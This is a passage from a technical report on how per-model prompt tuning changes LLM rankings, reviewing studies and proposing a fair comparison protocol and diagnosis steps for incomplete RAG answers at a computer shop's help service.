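For these two datasets, the researchers tuned only the instruction, using TextGrad with GPT-4o as the critic. The search could generate up to 24 new prompts per model, each based on five training questions. A new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored higher on 100 validation questions. GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%.

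| Model | Help Docs, original prompt | Help Docs, tuned prompt | Consultancy, original prompt | Consultancy, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.05% | 82.38% | 62.16% | 70.27% |
| B | 66.85% | 79.10% | 59.80% | 69.93% |
| C | 75.00% | 77.46% | 68.24% | 64.86% |
| D | 77.05% | 81.56% | 61.15% | 66.89% |
| E | 72.95% | 81.15% | 60.47% | 71.28% |
| Gap between best and worst (points) | 10.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

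On Help Docs, every model improved, and the weaker ones mostly improved more. Model B gained the most, over 12 points, but only moved from fifth place to fourth. Model A had tied with Model D for first place before tuning and led narrowly afterward. A developer who chose A with the original prompt would therefore have had no reason to switch, although A's lead over B shrank from 10.2 points to 3.3.

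On Consultancy, model C went from first place to last and model E from fourth to first. Most of C's fall came from the other models' gains of 5.7 to 10.8 points. With its original prompt, C would have come fourth against the other models' tuned prompts, but its own score also dropped by 3.4 points, which put it last. The search keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher on the validation questions, so C's new prompt must have done better there, but the improvement did not carry over to the test questions.

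On Consultancy, three of the ten pairs of models kept their order after tuning and seven reversed, so Kendall's τ is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40. On Help Docs, seven pairs kept their order, two reversed, and models A and D were tied before tuning, so τ is 0.53 after adjusting for the tie. These values are coarse because, with only five models, one more reversed pair lowers τ by about 0.2.

### What the tuned prompts changed

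Sadjoli and colleagues print one Help Docs question with model B's answers before and after tuning. A user asks how to save a solution quotation, a type of sales offer, when its items have been released. The reference answer makes three points: the user should set the status of the whole quotation to "Released", the items then change automatically, and the user can save the quotation. The retrieved page supports the first two points but does not cover saving.

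The original prompt restricted the model to answering from the question and the context. Model B replied in 42 words that the text covered how to accept a quotation but not how to save one. Like the shop's fallback instruction, this prompt had no instruction for handling partial evidence, and the model left out both points it could have reported.

The tuned prompt dropped the word "only" and called for a complete step-by-step guide covering "all critical steps and details", with definitions, a summary and an invitation to ask further questions. Model B's new answer was more than ten times as long and included both supported points. But it also said that there is no separate save action, which contradicts the reference and is not supported by the retrieved page. Completeness rose from 0 to 2 of 3 nuggets, but the answer became less faithful to its source.

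The tuned prompt contained several changes, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not test them separately, so the example does not show which one helped. The gain could have come from asking for every step, from dropping "only", or from both.

The largest gain on the company's own datasets was in document extraction, where the models had to read delivery notes and return the fields and values as JSON. With the original prompt, model B returned "null" where it should not have. The tuned prompt fixed this in the printed example, and over 96 test documents B's F1 score rose from 24.60% to 73.10%, which moved it from far behind models A and C to ahead of both. A null is a real omission if the delivery note contains the value, but only a formatting error if the prompt did not ask for that field.

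Some gains on the public datasets came from how answers were graded. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scorer took the last number in the response as the answer. Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but ended its sentence with "after 10 years", so the scorer recorded 10 as the answer. With the tuned prompt, which asked for the final answer at the end, D's accuracy rose from 81.33% to 93.00%, moving it from a tie for third place to first.

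Tuning could also create new errors. In one case, MIPRO's rewritten prompt did not clearly mark the worked examples as examples. Model E answered all of them before the real question, and the scorer graded its first answer, which was to an example. Sadjoli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o wrote the prompt as if model E could follow the layout without explanation.

### How reliable the new rankings are

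The test sets for the two retrieval tasks were small, with 61 questions for Help Docs and 74 for Consultancy. On Help Docs, raising the judge's rating of one answer by one point raises a model's average by 0.41 percentage points. After tuning, Model A led Model D on that test by a total of only two rating points across all the answers. Model E led Model A on Consultancy by a total of three rating points.

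A rough calculation shows which changes are probably too large to be chance. If a model's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on this scale, the standard error of its average is 30/√74 = 3.5 points on Consultancy and 30/√61 = 3.8 points on Help Docs. Model C's loss of 3.4 points could then easily be chance, while model B's gain of 12 points on Help Docs probably is not. Comparing the two prompts question by question would give a more precise answer.

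Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimization only once. How much this matters varies between studies:

- *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) ran the optimizer GEPA three times on Claude Opus 4.8, and the validation scores were 1.0, 0.55 and 1.0.
- *ESPO* (2026) compared two optimizers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 over three runs each. The standard deviations of their average accuracy were 1.16 and 1.81 points.
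- *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) found variation of under 2% in most settings when it repeated MIPROv2 and another optimizer, SIMBA, on Qwen3-32B.

Even a variation of one or two points could swap the ranks of models A and D on Help Docs. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) adds that two rankings of prompts can correlate highly and still lead to different prompt choices.

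τ can also be low because the models' scores differ too little to matter. On OpenbookQA, τ was −0.11, but all five tuned models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. Model A started at 66.4%, and adding a few worked examples without any tuning already raised it to 97.4%. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark with 15 models, found that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a mid-ranking model by several places. The typical effect of the prompt there was about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models.

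Two of the other datasets have more basic problems. The researchers tested on all 56 text-to-SQL examples, almost all of which they had also used for training or validation. For MMLU, the paper's table repeats the tuned scores from GSM8K. Leaving out MMLU lowers the average τ only slightly, from 0.23 over all eight datasets to 0.21.

The retrieval results also depend on a single judge, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a judge's prompt could change which of four models ranked first. A rating from 1 to 5 combines completeness with correctness, clarity and anything else that affects the judge's score, so a higher rating does not show how many more required facts an answer contains. Other researchers cannot rerun the comparison on the same models because the models are anonymous.

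### Most of the gain from one shared change

Aali and colleagues ran a similar comparison with six named models on seven benchmarks of reasoning and medical knowledge. They started from HELM, a Stanford framework that normally gives every model the same prompt, and used DSPy to produce alternative prompts. With the best prompt for each model, average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the benchmarks.

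Most of this gain did not require tuning the prompt for each model. With HELM's original prompt, the models averaged 60.5% across the benchmarks. Putting the same instruction into DSPy's format raised the average to 61.4%, and asking every model to reason step by step raised it to 66.2%. Optimizers that also chose examples and instructions for each model raised it only to 66.3%.

The reversals that Aali and colleagues highlight also appear with step-by-step reasoning alone:

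| Benchmark | Model | HELM's original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% | 34.7% |

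One likely reason is that o3 Mini already reasons before it answers, so the instruction added little, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode. Under the original prompt, a model that reasoned was therefore being compared with one that mostly did not. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires medical calculations, the change reduced o3 Mini's 13-point lead to a near tie.

Aali and colleagues switched the request for reasoning on or off while keeping the instructions and examples the same. On MedCalc-Bench, the request raised Qwen3 4B's average from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. These gains aren't enough reason for the shop to add the same request to its template, because step-by-step reasoning made answers much less complete in Tao and colleagues' test.

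Which model scores best after tuning can also depend on the optimizer. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o 75.3% to 68.7% when MIPROv2 tuned both prompts, but GPT-4o won 73.2% to 69.5% when GEPA tuned them. Aali and colleagues ran each optimization only once, and they chose each model's best prompt by its test score, which slightly inflates the reported gains.

Even the most expensive tuning run cost under $10, but the longer prompts raised the cost of every question. MIPROv2 added about 1,816 tokens to each prompt on average, compared with 164 for the step-by-step version.

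### Tests on newer models

Lesort and colleagues' chess study comes closest to a replication on 2026 models. It ran up to six optimizers on each model, three times each. With its best optimizer, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from third place to first:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.7% (original prompt) |
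| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |

No other pair of models changed places, so τ between the two rankings of all eight models is 0.86. The ranking was far more stable than in most of Sadjoli and colleagues' tests, mainly because the other five models were much weaker to begin with. Flash Lite led Muse Spark by only about as much as results varied between runs.

Four of the eight models showed no significant gain from any optimizer. MIPROv2 lowered the average accuracy of five models, and a method that only adds worked examples cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

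Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, mostly found no gain from tuning. They tested several optimizers on qwen3.8-flash and gpt-6, always comparing the tuned prompt with the original on the same day. The main exception was a financial analysis task, on which GEPA raised gpt-6's score by 0.14 but changed qwen3.8-flash's by only 0.002. The two models' scores had been within 0.04 of each other, so tuning widened the gap, whereas on Help Docs it had narrowed the gap.

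About a quarter of gpt-6's gain came from fitting the prompt to the scoring rules. GEPA, which had received feedback on each part of the score, wrote some of the scorer's requirements into the prompt. Something similar may have happened on Help Docs, where GPT-4o both criticised the prompts and graded the answers. If GPT-4o gives higher grades to answers with definitions and summaries, instructions to include them will raise the score even when the customer learns nothing new.

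Yang and Li conclude that tuning the prompt can correct errors of format and instruction-following but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for an output limit that is too low. When they capped the output at 150 tokens, all six methods scored near the minimum. They also found that one provider had sent some requests to a different model during outages without notice, and they excluded those results. Anyone comparing models through such a provider should log which model produced each answer.

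Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six prompt optimization methods on Claude Haiku 4.5, three times on each of four tasks. The tuned prompt scored below the untuned one in 49% of the 72 runs. On one task, however, all six methods improved the average score, by up to 6.8 points. That task required ratings in a JSON format that Haiku could produce but did not use by default.

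The tasks that benefited also depended on the model. Only one of the six methods improved Amazon's Nova Lite on the JSON task. On a different task, four methods improved Nova Lite but only one improved Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit on tasks with free-form answers, including summarisation, while Sadjoli and colleagues found large gains on their tasks. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used 20 training questions and Sadjoli and colleagues had 150 to 200 for the retrieval tasks. The starting prompts may also matter, because the original Help Docs prompt was one restrictive sentence that left plenty of room for improvement.

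Before a full search, Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 varied prompts, testing them on 20 separate questions, and going ahead only if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. But with 20 right-or-wrong questions, each answer is worth 5 points, so chance could easily produce such a lead. The shop would need more questions, or the more detailed scores from counting nuggets.

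Tuning can also correct unnecessary refusals. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested small models that either assign a question to a topic or reject it. The models that gained most had been rejecting too many questions, with Granite 4 Tiny gaining 28.8 points. After tuning, Qwen3.5 9B scored 95.74, close to the 96.01 of the best untuned model, Gemma 3 27B. Gemma might also have improved with tuning, so this does not show that the two are equally good. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one embedding model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults changed a ranking.

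The scoring used in the prompt search also affects how complete the tuned answers are. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The tuned prompt told the model to give only the final answer, and the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. That suits a maths test, which needs only the answer. If the shop's prompt search scored answers only on the absence of mistakes, it could select a prompt that makes them too short.

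## How to compare models fairly and find the cause of an incomplete answer

Tuning each model's prompt can change which model ranks first, so the result of a comparison depends on how the tester chose the prompts. Researchers measure different things depending on whether they give every model the same prompt, tune a prompt for each model, or test every model on a wide range of prompts.

### The same prompt for every model

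Giving every model the same prompt tests how well each one handles a common interface. Before *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, often under different conditions. HELM raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models and gave them all the same simple prompts with worked examples.

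Liang and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts simple because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language and do not need "model-specific incantations". This is the best argument for a static prompt. If a model reports all six laptop facts only after a long search for the right wording, a comparison of tuned prompts would hide that weakness.

The strongest objection is that no prompt is neutral. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some models may suit other prompts better. A comparison from the following year shows how much this can matter. Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, gave four models exactly the same prompts to put them on the same footing. They used prompts recommended by Gemini's developers only where these worked better for every model. On MMLU, they tried two shared prompts:

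| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.48% | 78.95% |
| Mixtral | 68.81% | 59.57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.75% | 70.07% |
| Gemini Pro | 65.22% | 62.09% |

Each column compares the models on a single prompt, yet Mixtral ranks second in one and last in the other. Differences in scoring could explain some of this drop. With the standard prompt, the first character of the reply counted as the answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the software searched the reply for an answer and recorded "C" if it found none.

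### A tuned prompt for each model

Testing a model with a tuned prompt shows what performance a deployer can get from it. Sadjoli and colleagues call this "application-centric" evaluation, and they call evaluation with a static prompt "model-centric". They argue that a company can change its prompt as well as its model, so it should look for the best combination. The computer shop will never use HELM's prompt on its help page, so a model's score with that prompt matters to the shop only if it predicts the model's score with the shop's own prompt.

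The main objection is that a tuned score depends on the tuning process as well as the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* as the average score a developer can expect on new questions after running a particular search with a particular budget. A different optimizer or a larger budget can change this score even if the model stays the same. A developer without time to retune after every model update may also never achieve it.

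### A range of prompts

Testing a model with many prompt templates shows the range of results that different users will get. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a model on many templates and report quantiles of the scores. The median describes typical performance. The 95% quantile, which only about one template in twenty exceeds, approximates what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 5% quantile describes what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

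This approach avoids judging a model by one prompt that happens to give it an unusually high or low score. *One prompt is not enough* found both cases among embedding models. The BGE models' published scores on several tasks were near the bottom of the range that other prompts produced, while Qwen3's score on one search task was near the top.

Testing 100 templates on every question would normally cost 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo and colleagues instead test a small share of the template-question pairs and estimate the rest. In the simplest version of their model,

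P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how good template i is and βⱼ how hard question j is. On MMLU, they could estimate the quantiles for 100 templates at the cost of testing two. However, the simple formula gives every question the same preference order among templates. That is a strong assumption, since Maia Polo and colleagues apply it to models whose best template may differ from question to question.

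The strongest objection is that the quantiles depend on which prompts are chosen. The shop's customers never see the template. They vary the question, so the shop would learn little about the answers they will get by testing a hundred paraphrases of "Answer the customer's question". It would learn more by testing a hundred ways of asking how to return a laptop. The distribution of templates matters more to a company whose staff use a model directly and write their own prompts.

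### One table, different winners

Let s(M, p) be the average completeness of model M with prompt p on the test questions. The three approaches then give these scores:

static score = s(M, p₀), where p₀ is the same prompt for every model

tuned score = s(M, p_M), where p_M is the prompt that a search chose for model M

quantile score = Q_q(M), the lowest value x such that at least a share q of the prompts score x or less

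Suppose that the shop tests two new models, G and H, on three templates. Template 1 is its static prompt, and the search for a tuned prompt can choose any of the three. The invented scores come from so many questions that chance plays no part:

| Completeness | Model G | Model H | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | G |
| Template 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | H |
| Template 3 | 0.64 | 0.50 | G |
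| **Static score** | 0.80 | 0.70 | G |
| **Tuned score** | 0.80 | 0.90 | H |
| **Median, Q₀.₅** | 0.64 | 0.70 | H |
| **Low end, Q₀.₀₅** | 0.60 | 0.50 | G |

If the shop is willing to tune its template and check it again after each update, it should choose H. If it has to keep template 1, perhaps because several other products use it, G is better. A company whose staff write their own prompts would choose H if it cares most about typical results, and G if it wants to protect the staff who get the worst results. Because the right choice depends on how the model will be used, a report that gives only one of the scores would mislead some readers.

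### Why the best observed score is too high

Each score in such a table is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Other authors call it the winner's curse.

Suppose the shop tests each of ten templates on 100 questions, and every template has a true completeness of 70%. If completeness varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, each template's average has a standard error of 30/√100 = 3 points. The observed averages therefore scatter around 70%, and the shop picks the highest.

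The inflation is

E[best observed score] − true score = κ_K × standard error

where κ_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, κ is 1.54, so the winning template appears to score 70 + 1.54 × 3 = 74.6% on average. The 4.6-point gain is entirely luck. The more templates the shop tries, the larger the inflation becomes:

| Equally good templates tried | κ_K | Average inflation with a standard error of 3 points |
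|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

The calculation assumes that the templates' errors are independent. If all ten templates are tested on the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together without giving any of them an advantage. If the errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 4.6 points to 3.3.

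Templates also usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. The real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard deviation of the independent errors. With ten templates and both values at 3 points, the winner appears 6.5 points better than the average template, but only half of that lead will remain on new questions.

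Hu and Tang also measured the effect in the optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2. They compared the scores that the optimizers used for selection with scores on 600 other questions. These are GEPA's average results for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it had only 16 validation questions:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions (points) | Gain on other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying general questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
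| Classifying bank customers' questions | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. On the first task, the real gain was large even though it was greatly overstated, so an inflated score does not mean that tuning failed.

### Held-out questions and equal budgets

A separate test set removes the average inflation, because the luck that helped a prompt win on the validation questions should not carry over to new ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this matters even though the model never trains on the questions, since the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data.

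A small held-out set removes the average bias but leaves a lot of noise. When small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, which reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Equal search budgets are necessary even with held-out questions, because trying more templates can find a better one. Suppose that the shop tries four templates on model G and sixteen on model H, all equally good, and compares the best validation scores. H gains an advantage of 5.3 − 3.1 = 2.2 points from luck alone, which held-out questions would remove. But if the templates really differ, with s and e both at 3 points as before, the top scorer of sixteen is truly 3.8 points better than the average template, and the top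 scorer of four is only 2.2 points better. H would then lead by 1.6 points on new questions only because the shop tried more templates on it.

Researchers define an equal budget in different ways. Aali and colleagues gave every model the same number of optimization trials. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set token limits, from 500,000 to 6.5 million. Under a token limit, a model that writes long reasoning gets fewer trials. This is fair if cost matters, but less so if the goal is to learn how good each model can become.

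Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tuned eleven open models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score, depending on the subject and the optimizer. Only part of that difference is luck, because the reference score averages over all the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights, and the winning prompt may really be better than the others.

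Choosing the best model also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 models and 500 software tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 points too high. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the tasks, each of the two came first only about 30% of the time, and the leading group contained 13 models. The shop can resample its test questions in the same way. If model H beats model G in only 60% of the samples, the shop should treat the two as tied and choose between them on price or speed.

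### A protocol for the comparison

A comparison for RAG can keep the task identical and still let each model receive it in a suitable form. The main difficulty is deciding which parts of the prompt belong to the task. One possible division for the shop is:

| Same for every model | May differ between models |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages and their order | Whether the instructions come before or after the passages |
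| The facts that a complete answer must contain | The wording that asks for completeness |
| Permission to use knowledge from outside the passages | Delimiters and headings inside the prompt |
| What to do when evidence is partial or missing | The wording of that fallback rule |
| The maximum length and format of the customer's reply | Worked examples that show them |
| The grader, the nugget list and the counting rule | The chat template |

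"Be concise" could belong in either column. If customers need short replies, the shop should set a limit for every model, such as 150 words. If the phrase is there only out of habit, the search can drop it.

The comparison then has seven steps:

1. Run the retriever once for each question and save the passages. Check that the longest prompt fits within every model's input limit.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets by topic, so that two wordings of the laptop question do not end up in different sets.
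3. Write one clear static prompt, including a rule for partial evidence, and use it as the starting point for every model.
4. Tune the prompt for each model with the same optimizer, the same budget and the same scoring. The score should reward completeness and penalise unsupported claims.
5. Read each tuned prompt before testing it. Reject any that changes the task, for example by dropping the word "only" from "use only the documents".
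6. Run the static and tuned prompts on the test questions. Hide the models' names from the grader.
7. Report both scores for every model, with the attempt rate, the evidence use rate, the share of unsupported claims, the length of the answers and the cost.

Each model also needs an output limit high enough to finish its answer, and the shop should report any reasoning setting it used.

Using the same test questions for every model makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult question lowers all their scores. Suppose each model's completeness score has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, but the difference between two models' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of only 25 points. With 150 shared questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 25/√150 = 2.0 points. With 150 separate questions for each model, it would be 30 × √(2/150) = 3.5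 points.

Comparing a model's static and tuned scores shows how much it depends on tuning. In the earlier example, model H gains 0.20 from tuning and model G gains nothing. The shop would have to weigh H's lead of 0.10 after tuning against the work of repeating the search when the provider releases a new version.

### How engineers look for the cause

A comparison can show that model A leaves out more facts than model B without explaining why. For *RAG Without the Lag*, Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues (2025) watched 12 engineers improve a system that answered questions from 220 hospital documents. The engineers used a debugging tool the researchers had built, which let them change any step and rerun it immediately.

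Eleven of the 12 engineers checked the retrieved passages before anything else. One explained that improving a prompt is of little use if the passages are wrong. Checking the passages first made sense in their task because the starting system supplied only five passages of 200 characters each. To fix incomplete answers, some engineers made the passages longer and others asked the model for a more comprehensive answer.

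All 12 engineers looked at how the output changed when they edited a prompt, but none used a concrete metric. Several wanted larger sets of test questions or a way to see prompt versions side by side. They often gave different or incorrect reasons for making the same change. A change can fix a particular answer without showing what caused the problem, especially if it combines longer passages with a new instruction.

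The sessions lasted only an hour, and Romero Lauro and colleagues did not ask the engineers to compare models. When two models answer differently from the same saved passages, the search for the cause should start with the text each model actually received.

### An order for the diagnosis

Suppose model A again reports two of the five facts in its passages and model B reports all five. The first five checks below use saved inputs and outputs, so they take little compute. The last two require new answers from the models.

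1. **Compare the rendered inputs.** Print the complete text that each model received, including its chat template. Confirm that both contain the instructions, the question and all five facts. If model A's input lacks the last passage, the problem is truncation, and new wording will not help.

2. **Check the stop reason.** Many providers return a code that distinguishes a normal end from an output limit or a content filter. If model A reached the limit, raise the limit and run the question again. A filter can also look like a failure of the model. Akter and colleagues found that, with its safety filters on, Gemini Pro responded to only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality.

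3. **Separate refusals from omissions.** If model A declined to answer, test the fallback instruction first. If it attempted the answer and stopped after two facts, the cause is more likely to be a cue about length or format, or the position of the evidence.

4. **Count the nuggets.** Record which facts are missing over several dozen questions. If they mostly come from the last passages, test a different order. If model A gives the main steps but leaves out deadlines and exceptions, test an instruction that names them.

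5. **Regrade the answers.** Ask a person to look for every fact that the grader marked as missing, without knowing which model wrote the answer. If the person finds "a month" where the list requires "30 days", decide whether that is close enough and apply the same rule to both models.

6. **Change one cue at a time.** Keep everything else the same and make each change in both models. Testing only model A would show whether the change helps, but not whether it explains the difference from model B.

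7. **Repeat the runs.** Generate several answers with each version before deciding that a cue matters.

For the last two steps, the shop might record the average number of facts over five runs. These results are invented:

| Change to the template | Model A, facts out of 5 | Model B, facts out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Task instruction after the passages | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Fallback rule allows partial answers | 2.6 | 5.0 |
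| "Without headings" removed | 4.4 | 5.0 |

If model A's count varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 facts, the standard error of a difference between two rows is 0.75 × √(2/5) = 0.47. The first two changes raised the count by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Removing "without headings" raised it by five standard errors and closed most of the gap between the models, so that cue probably caused most of model A's omissions on this question.

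The shop should then test the change on other questions. It should also test it together with any other change it plans to keep, because two cues can interact. Sclar and colleagues' results on formatting show that making one improvement at a time does not reliably lead to the best combination.

### How much identical runs differ

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose the most probable token each time, but it does not guarantee identical answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The table shows the number of different answers divided by the number of runs:

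| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Slightly reworded prompts, temperature 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.24 is the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs, so it corresponds to about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. Even perfectly stable output would score 1/30, or 0.03. Nicholson interprets 0.24 as meaning that the model gave a different output about a quarter of the time, but the same score can result from very different rates of change. If one text appeared 24 times and six others once each, a run would differ from the usual answer 20% of the time. If the seven were equally common, it would do so about 86% of the time.

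Rewording the prompts produced more distinct answers, but GPT-4o-mini already gave several different answers with the original wording. Nicholson compared the words in the answers and did not check whether facts were missing. The experiment also left out refusals, which would be the most important change between runs for the shop.

When a model is rerun on the same prompt, the correctness of its answers seems to vary less than their wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with identical settings on 6,596 phrasings of school maths problems. The text differed between runs, but only 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed between right and wrong, about equally in both directions. A long RAG answer could be less stable than a single number, since it could omit any of its facts.

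Some of the variation comes from hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ depending on the processor and how requests are grouped. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often cannot control these factors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the resulting changes in token probabilities were similar across models, negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, and largest between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding differences are therefore most likely to change an answer where the model gives similar probabilities to stopping and to adding another fact.

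Repeated runs also matter when comparing models. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the scores from 30 runs of different models overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking.

For a fixed budget, however, more questions usually help a model comparison more than repeats do. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of completeness between questions, σ_r the standard deviation between runs on the same question, n the number of questions and r the number of runs on each. The standard error of a model's average is

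√((σ_q² + σ_r²/r) / n)

With σ_q at 30 points and σ_r at 15, one run on each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Five runs per question reduce it only to 3.1, while running 500 different questions once each reduces it to 1.5. Repeats are most useful for explaining one incomplete answer, because the question is fixed and only the runs can vary.
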